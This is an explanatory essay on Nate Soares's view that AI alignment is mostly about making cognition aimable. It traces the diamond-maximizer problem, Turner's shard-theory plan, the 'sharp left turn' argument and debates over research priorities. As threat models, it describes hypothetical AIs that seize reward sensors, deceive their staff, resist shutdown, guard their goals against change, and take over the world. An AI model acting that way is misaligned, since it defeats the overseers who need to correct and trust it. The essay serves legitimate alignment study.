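# Nate Soares's view that alignment is mostly about making AI aimable at all

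## The diamond problem and the dispute over training for it, 2015 to 2022

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the ends its makers intend. It involves choosing a goal that would be good to give a powerful machine, and building a machine that really pursues that goal. The choice raises familiar questions about whose values count and who decides. Nate Soares thinks that most of the difficulty lies in building the machine, and that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI pursue any particular goal, even an uncontroversial one. He restated this view in a short post in January 2023, but the reasoning behind it is older, and much of it developed around a thought experiment about diamonds.

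Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its present name in 2013. Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) that Soares left Google to join MIRI in 2014. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Gioino, they argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would have aims nobody chose and would almost certainly wipe out humanity.

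MIRI's early technical work already kept the two halves roughly apart. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, has one chapter on "highly reliable agent designs" and another on "value specification". In June 2015, days after Soares became MIRI's executive director, a reader asked him in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* what MIRI took to have intrinsic value. He answered that MIRI had no working definition and that he did not want programmers to write one in by hand. He hoped instead for a system that could work out what its makers meant and act on that. This approach postpones the choice of goal but still requires making a machine act on what it has worked out. To study that problem by itself, researchers wanted a goal as dull as possible.

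### A goal with nothing complicated in it

Yudkowsky proposed the diamond problem in *Diamond maximizer* (April 2015). The task is to write down a program that would turn about as much of the universe into diamond as physics allows, if someone ran it on a physically impossible but finite computer. The program may use any finite amount of computing power, and a correct description of it is enough to solve the problem, even if nobody builds it.

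The goal has an exact definition. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The score of a whole history of the universe, h, is then

U(h) = Σᵢ τᵢ(h)

where τᵢ(h) is the time, measured along the path of carbon atom i through spacetime, for which that atom has its four carbon neighbours. An early version of the definition had three neighbours in place of four, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, queried it. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours make graphite, so a machine that obeyed the first draft would have filled the universe with pencil lead. That sort of slip is at least easy to spot and correct, which is the reason for choosing diamonds.

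A goal this precise avoids several well-known problems. It does not require conveying complex human values. It should have no strange extreme case that satisfies its wording but defeats its purpose, and no unforeseen maximum at something people would not recognise as diamond. Unlimited computing power also removes the objection that the right calculation is too slow to run.

The agent still has to model itself as part of the world, because its computer is a physical object inside the universe it is reshaping. Otherwise it may see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own hardware. It has to keep its goal while it modifies itself, and to build other agents that share the goal. It needs a decision theory that works when other agents can predict its decisions, since it may meet such agents. It also has to identify diamonds under whatever physics turns out to be true. This last problem is an example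 of ontology identification, which means tying a goal to the same things in the world when the agent's model of the world changes. Yudkowsky also described a simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer sealed off from the world and meets no agents like itself. He thought ontology identification was the main difficulty left in that version, and he had no solution to either one.

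The inference he drew is the starting point of Soares's view. If alignment were hard only because human values are complex, giving an AI the goal of making diamonds instead should be easy. It is still extremely hard, so some of the difficulty must come from elsewhere.

The argument is logically sound, but it shows only that some of the work of alignment is separate from human values. Soares later claimed that most of it is, and the thought experiment doesn't measure the proportion. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the article that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about. He was mildly questioning the usefulness of the exercise, but his comment can also be read as support for Soares, because if removing human values from the problem saves little work, they accounted for little of it.

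### What happens to the goal when the physics changes

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the site where the diamond maximizer appeared, illustrates the problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards. AIXI cannot pursue diamonds as it stands, because each of its hypotheses is a black box that predicts, say, the next bits from a webcam, and there is no general rule for opening an arbitrary black box and counting the carbon inside. Telling AIXI to seek pictures of diamonds does not help, since the easiest way to get them is to take over the webcam.

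So suppose the programmers restrict the hypotheses. They know about atoms and have never heard of nuclei. They build an agent whose every candidate universe is a large collection of indivisible atoms, with carbon as object type 6. Now the goal is easy to write: count the type-6 objects linked to exactly four other type-6 objects. For each possible action a, the agent works out

E[D | a] = Σₕ P(h | observations) · D(h, a)

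where h runs over the candidate universes and D(h, a) is the diamond count in universe h after the action. It takes the action with the highest expected count. If the universe really consisted of indivisible atoms, this would be a diamond maximizer.

Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person in its place would decide that "carbon" had meant six-proton nuclei all along and carry on, but the agent isn't programmed to do this. If its model can change to one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the model no longer contains any object of type 6, so the instruction gives every future the same score. If the programmers have fixed the model so that only atomic universes are allowed, the simplest explanation still open to the agent is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and feeds the output to the webcam.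 Diamonds in front of the webcam are then simulated and do not count, so the agent acts to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation. It is hard to say what that would look like to us.

The Arbital article calls the missing step "utility rebinding" but offers no candidate formula for it. Rebinding is difficult partly because it requires new choices. An agent that has just learned of neutrons must decide whether to count carbon-14, which is heavier but bonds the same way, as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition settles this in advance with its clause about neutrons, but only because he already knew that neutrons exist. The problem can also arise without a revolution in physics. An agent that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds has changed its model too, and that could happen early in its development.

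Soares gave readers the same example in the 2015 question session. He wanted to avoid a machine that decides no six-proton nucleus is "true carbon" and searches the whole universe for a hidden supply of it.

These failures arise in agents whose programmers write the goal by hand in terms of a fixed model of the world. People who learn chemistry still want diamond rings, so human minds, at least, can carry their goals over to a new understanding of the world tolerably well without a formula. That doesn't settle whether a machine trained on examples would do the same, which was the pressing question by 2022.

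### The same problem for trained systems

Modern AI developers score a neural network's outputs with a loss function or a reward, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the score. They do not write a goal into the network directly. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and item 19 restates the diamond problem for systems trained this way. He wrote that developers can aim such a system at a function of the data that reaches it, but that there is no known method for using losses, sensory inputs or rewards to make anything inside it point at particular things in its environment.

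A developer who wants diamonds must reward a measurable signal, such as a webcam image, that usually goes with diamonds. A system that comes to pursue that signal can get it by making diamonds or by seizing the sensor, and Yudkowsky expects a powerful enough system to prefer seizing the sensor. He allows that a trained system might end up with a goal about the outside world by accident, as humans did, at least in part, but he objects that nobody can bring this about on purpose.

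At the start of the list, Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AI that completed some vast engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even if it did not share exact human values. He still thinks choosing the right values is hard. He writes later in the list that human values are too complicated to teach a machine on the first attempt, which is one reason he would rather not try. The list therefore supports Soares's ranking only if the first powerful AI is given a limited task. For an AI meant to run the future according to human values, Yudkowsky considers both choosing the values and aiming the AI at them out of reach.

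Producing a method would refute the claim that none is known. In October 2022, Alex Turner sketched one for the diamond problem.

### Turner's training plan

Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He and Quintin Pope had proposed shard theory, an account of how values form in the human brain. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes it. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that is active only in some contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system fires, and the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke, become a little stronger and more general. After many such events, the person has something like a friendship shard. On this theory, people have many such influences rather than a single written goal.

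Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, told a story in which the same process gives an AI a lasting interest in diamonds. He says that the details are invented and that there was no experiment. In the story, a large network first learns about the world from unlabelled data and by imitating people in simulations. The data contain more diamonds than usual, including scenes in which people walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of this stage, the network should have a concept of diamond close to the human one.

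The trainers then put the network in control of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. To keep it from learning "approach shiny things", they swap the diamond for a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs, and penalise the network for approaching those. Turner expects the simplest change that fits all these cases to be a rule of the form "if a diamond is near, go to it", which builds on the network's existing concept of a diamond and is the beginning of the diamond shard. At this stage the system has no information about its own training and cannot fake its responses.

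The system then trains on a curriculum of harder tasks: walking to a diamond, winning simulated games of chess, and solving mazes in the real world. Each task ends near a diamond and with a reward. The system also picks up other shards, for games or for gaining power, but diamonds are present at every reward, so the diamond shard should grow the most. The trainers also offer gambles, penalizing the system for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five, which pushes the system towards the larger expected number.

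Eventually the system becomes able to think about its own thinking and its own training. Turner's argument here is short. An agent that judges plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to will notice that some plans would weaken its interest in diamonds. Those plans lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects them. It can also protect itself in ways people cannot, by testing a change on a sealed-off copy or by going back to a saved version of itself if its drives have shifted. (By this point it has also taken over the world and killed everyone. Turner allows this, since the exercise is about diamonds.)

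The last stage is what he calls a values handshake. The shards still conflict. The urge to look at a nearby diamond might make the agent miss a brief chance to collect 100 more elsewhere, when collecting first and looking afterwards would serve both drives better. The agent rewrites itself to remove such conflicts and settles into one stable set of preferences, in which diamonds carry the most weight because the diamond shard was strongest beforehand.

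The plan addresses ontology identification without requiring anyone to define diamond. The system steers by a learned concept of typical diamonds, and because that concept keeps earning reward, there is no pressure in training to replace it with something alien. Turner points out that people also come to value diamonds without exact definitions. A later commenter in the debate made a related point about GPT-4, which can describe a diamond's crystal structure, optical properties and price. The commenter argued that so many linked facts should be enough to locate the same concept inside any other model of the world. This partly answers the 2015 worry about finding diamonds in a machine's model. It leaves item 19 mostly unresolved because, as the commenter conceded, a system can describe diamonds perfectly well and pursue something else.

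Turner listed open questions of his own, and one of them is a version of the ontology identification problem. Suppose the system has taken itself for a robot and then discovers that it is a program spread across a server farm. Turner did not know whether its drive to be near diamonds would still mean anything. But he thought his open questions looked like ordinary research problems, unlike the search for a reward that no superintelligence could exploit.

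### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

Soares replied within days. He first objected that training on diamonds produces a dim robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence. To make the robot think, he argued, the trainers must add tasks that require thinking, and the rewards then build up drives that are unrelated to diamonds and connected instead with understanding the world or using memory well.

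Turner pointed to the chess and the mazes, which are in the curriculum for this purpose, and said he did not mind if some of the agent's drives concerned understanding the world. He has the stronger argument on this narrow point, because the plan begins with a network that has already learned a great deal and does not limit training to diamonds. But Soares had anticipated the extra tasks, and his worry about the drives they leave behind leads to the question of what happens to all these drives later.

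Soares next objected that the system would learn things that go along with diamonds, such as glitter, a certain cut of stone, or being near diamonds rather than increasing their number. Turner asked why it would learn only these and not diamonds too. He then agreed that this was one of his main worries, but said he expected fairly simple measures to deal with it. His own story partly supports Soares's objection. Among the drives present at the handshake, he lists being near diamonds and seeing diamonds alongside acquiring them, and he relies on the gambles to have made the drive to acquire them the strongest. Neither man had an experiment to cite on whether the gambles would do this.

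Soares's most important objection concerned reflection, in which a mind examines its own drives and settles the conflicts between them. He argued that the outcome depends heavily on how the mind settles them, and gave human examples. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this about themselves may decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about near ones. The stronger feeling does not always win, either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel only faint unease about it, and on reflection side with the unease. So an AI with a strong diamond drive among many others might reflect and end up wanting something else. Soares said he could find no argument in Turner's post that it would settle on diamonds.

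Turner answered that Soares was looking at the wrong part of the post. He repeated the argument from value drift, that an agent that chooses mainly by counting diamonds will not choose to become one that makes fewer. He called the argument "pretty strong" but said that the subject needed much more serious thought, perhaps a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave, and that Soares's worry was still unresolved.

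Turner's argument assumes that the diamond shard already controls how the agent weighs plans about its own future, which is what Soares was questioning. Another commenter argued that the drives most likely to survive reflection are the ones wired into the part of the mind that does the reflecting, and those might be drives to investigate or to gain power. A diamond drive could be more like a craving for ice cream, which a person feels and plans around but would never write into their principles. One reader suggested a remedy that fits shard theory, which was to treat self-examination as one more situation and reward the system for reaching pro-diamond conclusions in it. That might work, but it would have to happen while the system was still too simple to say what its trainers hoped to hear. An early commenter on the plan also doubted the premise that what a network learns first will last.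 Each training step changes a very large network only a little, and the commenter suspected that the order of lessons might matter less as networks grow.

All three objections came from a disagreement about what the exercise was for. Soares said the diamond problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises for a single simple thing, even in an unrealistic model with unlimited computing power, because whoever could do that would have learned how to point cognition at targets in general. It had never been to build an AI that makes a fair amount of diamond while spending resources on other things. In his view, Turner's recipe would not teach anyone how to point cognition at targets in general, even if it worked a little.

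Turner thought MIRI should not have posed the diamond problem, and he did not claim to have solved it. He called pure diamond maximizers "anti-natural", apparently meaning that training does not tend to produce minds that maximize a single quantity. He thought making one would be extremely hard and unnecessary. The counterpart of his diamond AI is a system that really helps people but also has other goals, and does not perfectly maximize human values. He also thought it was harmful to assume unlimited computing power, because this leads researchers to imagine an agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score, and he believed nobody could align such an agent. In December 2022 he added a note to his post stressing that it did not aim to produce a maximizer.

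If an AI with a strong but impure interest in human welfare would treat people well, then Turner is right that MIRI chose too hard a test, and aiming an AI looks much easier than Soares believes. Soares expects the impurities to determine the outcome. He thinks a powerful mind pursuing fragments of its training goals would fill the universe with something other than diamond, even if it had formed a diamond shard. Turner asked why the diamond shard would not prevent the AI from choosing such a plan. He also compared his recipe to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which is sound advice even though the adviser cannot explain how the trained network recognises a cat.

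## What Soares said in January 2023 and how readers answered

By January 2023, when Soares described the diamond problem, people had several times responded by proposing training methods that might, for all they knew, make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He named nobody, though Turner's plan from three months earlier fits the description. Soares suspected that these replies came from a misunderstanding of his overall view of alignment, and on 30 January he published a short post to clear it up.

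Soares writes in the opening sentence that "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all. Cognition here means the work a mind does in modelling the world, planning and choosing actions. The title on MIRI's website has the cautious phrase "in large part", but a mirror of the copy he posted on the EA Forum, under the account name So8res, preserves a stronger title, *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*. The stronger title is closer to "the lion's share", which appears in the opening sentence of both versions. Soares warns at the top that he is explaining the view and not arguing for it.

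### The claims in the post

The misunderstanding involves what Soares calls a "goal slot". A satellite navigation device has something like one, since the driver can type in any address and the same software will find the route. People who heard Soares say that aiming an AI is hard sometimes thought he meant that every practical AI will have such a slot, that it will hold a random goal by default, and that the hard part is putting our own goal there instead. He says he does not believe this.

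Soares expects the first minds that people build to have no slot for specifying a goal. He expects each to be a pile of kludges, improvised mechanisms that work in the cases they developed to handle but have no general principle behind them. The kludges will be connected in messy ways, like badly written software. He thinks what such a mind ends up doing will depend on the details of how it reflects.

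Developers could try to build a mind that has a slot, or something close to one. The slot would have to stay in place while the mind worked, including when it examined itself. Soares thinks that building this requires a mastery of cognition in its own right, and that researchers are very unlikely to gain it if they simply look for whatever produces a mind. They would have to favour approaches that people can read and steer. If he is right, developers who take the quickest route to a powerful AI probably won't learn how to aim it.

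He also expects that by the time an AI is a full superintelligence, it will have resolved most of its internal conflicts and will behave as if it had one particular goal. He guesses that its internals will be tidy by then too. But by then the AI will not let anyone change its goal, and earlier, while people can still alter it, it has no slot where they could put one.

Soares also thinks it is reasonable to say an AI is "pursuing some objective" while it is still a mess, as long as it can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He made the same point in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (October 2023), where he expected dangerous AIs to behave roughly as if they cared about outcomes, but made no claim about their internals. He admits that this way of talking may have caused some of the confusion, because people hear that an AI will pursue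 an objective and picture a slot with the objective in it.

### Temporary slots and settled goals

One commenter asked whether Soares meant a temporary or a permanent slot. The commenter expected AIs to have temporary slots, because they are a natural way to coordinate a complicated system. For a robot to walk, for example, some part of it has to hold the instruction "left foot forward" for a moment so that its limbs do not trip over each other. A permanent slot would sit at the top of the system, hold one fixed goal and take no correction from below. The commenter doubted that AIs would have one while people could still shape their goals, partly because such designs rarely work.

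This distinction weakens Soares's contrast between a mind with a clean goal and a tangle without one. An AI could be well organised, take on one task after another, and have no ultimate goal stored anywhere. The distinction also helps explain why Soares isn't reassured by AI products that do what their users ask. Someone who gives a chatbot an instruction is filling a temporary slot. Soares worries about what a much more capable system would pursue across all its tasks once it had thought about itself.

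Other readers questioned whether a superintelligence would settle on a goal. Under So8res's copy of the post, the reader PabloAMC pointed out that humans, the only general intelligences so far, seem to stay uncertain about their goals. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit Soares's writing, answered with the example of an AI that sets out to make water and then learns that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or the heavier deuterium. Parts of the AI might compete over which kind to make and keep undoing each other's work. The AI might instead decide on reflection that it had wanted heavy water all along, or it might put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light.

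Bensinger took Soares to be ruling out only the fight. Each side would gain by disabling the other, or both could get more of what they wanted by merging into one agent with a compromise goal. PabloAMC was thinking of an AI that remains unsure what its goal means. Such an AI might avoid irreversible steps in case it learned more, and a goal that referred to what some human had intended might never become clear-cut.

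Bensinger reads "a particular goal" as any consistent way of trading one thing off against another. This makes Soares's prediction easier to believe but less specific. Turner's diamond AI would fit the prediction after its values handshake, even though it would still have several interests, because it would then trade them off consistently.

### The sharp left turn

Nothing in the January post explains why a goal instilled by training should fail to last. Soares had given his reasons in 2022, in a post about what he called the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI starts to work really well in areas far beyond its training. He was not talking about an AI that rewrites its own code, though he thought that was one way it could happen. He had in mind the sort of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. The argument runs roughly as follows:

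1. At some point a team trains an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world.
2. Its abilities extend this far because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every sum about bags of apples. Soares compares good thinking to a well that a system slides into once training has pushed it far enough.
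3. Good thinking can serve many different objectives. The objective is a "free parameter", and nothing of similar strength pulls it towards the one the developers wanted.
4. The slide also breaks restraints that the developers trained in earlier. A capable system has a reason to survive whatever it is pursuing, and a habit of accepting shutdown gets in the way.

Soares concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment. In *Sharp Left Turn*, a defender of the argument says that people in the field often miss the part about specific dynamics and think Soares is only observing that capabilities have so far generalized better than good behaviour.

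Soares illustrates the argument with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking carries over well because it taught the AI to think accurately, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to deceive the staff when deception is useful.

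Soares offers human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genes. People now understand genetics, but they did not start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Their abilities, meanwhile, took them to the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

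This is a single case, and Soares reports several replies he had already heard. One is that natural selection was not a very intelligent designer. Others are that humans may not have been far above the evolutionary trend, or that their sudden advantage may have come from culture, which AIs would have to share with us. He declined to pursue these points and said he was summarising his position "instead of arguing for it". He also conceded that human developers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had.

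The comparison is weakest as evidence that a goal will be lost. Humans kept their drives when they became clever. They still love good food, and Soares himself notes that clever people are eager for more accurate beliefs and don't want to replace their pleasures with calculations of fitness. Humans don't pursue fitness itself, but none of their ancestors ever had it in mind. An AI might have a good concept of what its developers want before its abilities take off, as Turner's plan assumes. If that concept already governed the AI's choices, human history would be some reason to expect it to last. If the AI had only picked up drives that happened to fit the developers' aim, the same history suggests that it would keep those drives and drop the aim.

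The fourth step is also more convincing about shutdown than about goals. An AI that wanted people to flourish would have a reason to resist being switched off, but no obvious reason to stop wanting people to flourish. If the objective is a free parameter, nothing in the third step moves it away from wherever training left it. To conclude that the AI's goals would change, Soares has to rely on the account in the January post, where the AI has no single objective before the turn and forms one afterwards by reflecting on its messy motivations.

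Soares's argument is hard to test in advance because he expects AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. He therefore does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. He admitted this was inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might also change it, though he could only hope to recognise those levels when he saw them.

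Soares's ranking also requires that choosing a target be comparatively easy. He argues that nobody needs to write down what goodness is, because people can instead specify a process for working out what humans value. The choice also looks easy to him partly because he would postpone most of it. He thought even that process was too hard a goal for humanity's first powerful AI, which its makers would probably have to deploy in a hurry. He recommended giving that AI a simple, limited task that would end the period of danger, and leaving the larger question to some more reliable process afterwards.

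Soares considered aiming AI a normal scientific problem, of a kind humanity has solved many times before. He said one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views was that he thought it was extraordinarily hard. He was pessimistic because he saw almost nobody working on it.

### Two meanings of "at all"

Pointing cognition at anything at all could mean getting an AI to pursue some stable target, no matter which. It could also mean choosing a specific target, even a dull one, and getting the AI to pursue it.

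Soares expects a superintelligence to end up with a stable goal without any help, so his concern seems to be that nobody can choose what that goal is. In 2022 he listed directing a capable AI towards an objective "of your choosing" among the core challenges. His example was Yudkowsky's problem of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability, producing strawberries rather than something else shows that the AI's makers can direct it, and stopping afterwards shows that they can restrain it.

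The January post is less clear about this. In it, Soares describes the diamond problem as an attempt to draw attention to building a mind around something like a goal slot. This surprised one reader, who had thought the problem was to make an AI care about diamonds specifically. The reader believed that, with infinite computing power, it was simple to build an agent that was very good at maximizing something if it didn't matter what, but had no idea how to make one maximize diamonds.

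When the question came up again in December 2023, a commenter on MIRI's side, apparently Bensinger, said that the diamond problem is about getting specific intended content into an AI's goals, and that a stable maximizer of some random physical structure would not be enough. Someone asked whether the problem would be easier if the structure could be random, as long as it was always the same one and existed in the real world. The commenter expected it would be, but thought nobody had solved that version either. The questioner doubted that any real system robustly maximizes any fixed quantity, or that such a system would be practical.

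Another participant wondered why anyone would want one. An engineer who needed diamonds could ask an AI to plan the layout of a factory, order the equipment, supervise a day's construction and clean the output of one machine, with fences and timers to limit accidents. The commenter on MIRI's side replied that a sensible developer should work this way, using the weakest AI that can do each piece. The point of solving the diamond problem was to become less confused about goals and planning, so people could build powerful systems out of parts they understood.

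In the best-known objection to Soares's wording, a reader of the January post wrote that people can already point powerful cognition at certain things, such as winning at chess, and that the real problem is pointing it at whatever we want. Another reader answered that it is easy to build a narrow AI that knows only about chess, but very hard to build one that knows about the whole world, can act in all sorts of situations, and consistently cares only about chess. That seems right. A chess program represents only the board, so it never discovers that its pieces are made of something else, and it never reflects on whether it would rather do something other than win. But the objection shows that "at all" is a poor choice of words. Soares means aiming a general intelligence at a target that somebody has picked, which is close to the wording the objector wanted.

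Aiming and choosing are harder to separate, however, when the target is one that people pick. The choice of diamonds can be stated in a line or two, and the rest is aiming. But if the target is human welfare, somebody or something has to determine what counts as welfare in situations nobody has thought of, and it is unclear whether that work is part of choosing the target or hitting it. Soares's ranking depends on either counting most of this work as aiming or handing it to the AI.

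### An AI pointed mostly at X

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of brain-like AI, asked about an intermediate case in which an AI's kludges point disproportionately towards some goal X, and the AI then reflects and makes itself more coherent. He thought it might or might not end up pursuing X, and he had no strong reason to expect either. He wished that everyone, including Soares, would say whether they were reasoning about the worst case. His uncertainty put him among the optimists on whether doom is 99% likely, but among the pessimists on whether there is strong reason to believe that any particular plan will work.

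Soares denied that he was reasoning about the worst case. He said he was speaking from a model that many readers did not share and that he had not particularly tried to argue for. His answer depended largely on what Byrnes meant by "pointed". Soares thought some kind of pointing might let X survive reflection, but that it would be hard to achieve. If "pointed" meant the result of naive training, he thought the AI would very probably fail to optimise for X after reflection. He also suspected that he saw the process as more fragile than Byrnes did, since a single kludge pointing the wrong way could spoil the outcome.

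He was less certain of this than his reputation suggests. "You can maybe get one nine here; I doubt you can get three," he wrote. One nine is 90% confidence and three nines are 99.9%. He was much more confident of disaster because he saw many separate ways for things to go wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that aiming fails with probability 0.9, and that two other obstacles, independent of it and of each other, each prove fatal with probability 0.7. The chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009, or just under 1%. Even if aiming were certain to succeed, the chance would be only 9%. The calculation assumes independence, though. The overall chance is higher if a civilisation that managed to aim its AIs would probably also be competent enough to deal with the other obstacles.

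Byrnes answered that he was probably very pessimistic about naive training too. He was unsure about the least bad plan he knew, which he described in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). The plan applies to an AI that learns a model of the world and learns to assign a good or bad value to each of its thoughts. He compares it to a person hearing their greatest hero say that the Moon is wonderful. The person starts to feel good about any thought involving the Moon, and may collect Moon trading cards, train as an astronaut or oppose a villain who wants to blow up the Moon.

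In the AI's case, developers would wait until it had learned the concept of human flourishing from ordinary language. They would find the pattern of activity that represents the concept, perhaps by seeing what becomes active when a person in a video says the words, and then check that it represents flourishing and not people talking about flourishing. They would set the value of that pattern very high and the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes says he does not know what the AI would do next, but he finds it at least plausible that it would do good things, leading to a world much better than today's though nowhere near the best possible.

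Byrnes sees several ways for reflection to ruin the plan. To be competent, the AI would need to attach some value to useful habits, such as keeping a to-do list, and nothing in its code would mark these as only means to an end. It might think about the meaning of life and choose the habits over human flourishing. Byrnes is somewhat reassured that a habit should inherit less value than the goal it serves, so flourishing would start with much more value. He offers less reassurance about what happens when the AI learns enough to split the concept of flourishing into parts that no longer go together. The developers would have no control over how it recombined them.

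Like Turner, Byrnes expects an agent to reject plans that its present values count as bad, so he does not think that the AI would fool itself. Someone who loves the Moon, for example, would not choose to believe that it is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A commenter replied that people do this all the time, citing bodybuilders who inject oil that only looks like muscle and people who value "peace and harmony" but merely avoid arguments, leaving conflicts unsolved. If an agent already counts the paper circle as the Moon, it will reject the correction because of its present values. An agent's tendency to preserve its values therefore helps only if training got those values right.

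Another commenter on Soares's post thought the outcome might depend on whether the AI preferred simple values when it reflected. If it did, a pile of kludges that mostly produced diamond could turn into a pure diamond maximizer. Otherwise, the AI would probably want something complicated and still make a lot of diamond along the way. Byrnes replied that developers couldn't just put such a preference in. They would have to guess whether training had produced a kludge in favour of simplicity, and whether it would be active when the AI examined itself. He thought influencing that process would be hard but not impossible, and he was working on it but had no great ideas yet.

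## Which research should come first, 2022 to 2026

If Soares is right that most of the difficulty lies in aiming, researchers should favor methods that produce AI people can understand and steer, even when other methods give stronger results sooner. They should also study simplified agents such as the diamond maximizer, because people who are confused about how to aim an ideal agent are unlikely to succeed with a real one. They can leave most questions about human values until later, since correct answers are no use until people can make an AI act on them.

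In July 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans, asking whether each would help keep an AI on target after the sharp left turn, when its abilities leap ahead of its training. He wrote most of the survey as imaginary conversations with the plans' supporters and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them, so the survey is a better guide to his priorities than to the plans' merits.

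### The plans Soares liked and disliked

One proposal, which he attributed to Owen Cotton-Barratt, was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objected that this sets a goal without explaining how to achieve it. He also thought truthfulness was a harder target than diamond, because a definition of it has to cover what the AI's operators believe, what the AI may honestly leave out, and which ways of translating its alien concepts into human ones count as manipulation. He thought anyone who could keep a powerful AI truthful would have solved the diamond problem along the way.

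Soares exchanged emails with Stuart Armstrong, whose company was working with image classifiers. In the company's labelled pictures, the expression on a face always matched the word written on it. The classifier was then given a smiling face with SAD written across it. It was meant to detect that either feature could explain its labels, so that it could ask a person which one mattered. Armstrong hoped to extend the method until an AI would update its goal whenever its model of the world changed. Soares admitted that this general aim sounded promising, but he doubted that image classifiers would teach anyone much about it. He thought asking for clarification was a useful extra if developers could already get a powerful AI to pursue the goal they were trying to give it.

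He was happier with John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. The hypothesis is that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds should form many of the same ones. If so, researchers might find the concept of diamond in an alien mind, and find it again after the mind had revised its understanding of physics. Soares called this the first step in directing an AI's motivations at a chosen concept, though he did not believe the hypothesis in the form the plan requires. He also replied with a sad face when the Wentworth in his imagined dialogue admitted that he was now mostly trying to describe human values.

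Soares endorsed interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, but expected it to solve the hard part of alignment only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI's design would have to be easy to aim, and the tools would have to give people enough understanding to aim it. He was sceptical of all three. He also approved of MIRI-supported theorists, such as Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, who were studying poorly understood aspects of cognition. He expected such work to take a century at the previous decade's rate of progress.

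Soares wanted many more attempts, even ones he thought would fail. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans like Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds were good. If each plan independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" because so few people were trying.

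All these verdicts depend on Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn. Soares attributes to Vivek Hebbar the objection that each step of training teaches an AI a little about how to get things done and a little about what its trainers want. Soares answers that many of the AI's gains will come from outside training, much as people get a great deal of their ability from culture and textbooks. If he is wrong about that, ordinary work on training is also work on making AI aimable, and the field was neglecting the problem much less than he thought.

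### The side effects of learning to aim

By October 2023, Soares saw a serious problem with the kind of research he had been recommending. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicted that anyone who really understood a trained network would find an appalling tangle inside it. People would have to untangle it before they could aim it. Untangling it would also make it more capable, because a tangled system is inefficient and sometimes works against itself. Soares guessed that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in aiming. Someone nearby could then use the new insights to build a stronger AI that nobody knew how to aim.

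This undercuts his wish for a larger field. If he is right, every researcher who joins also brings the danger closer, unless something prevents other people from using the results. He has no example of this happening, and he presents the order of the gains as a guess.

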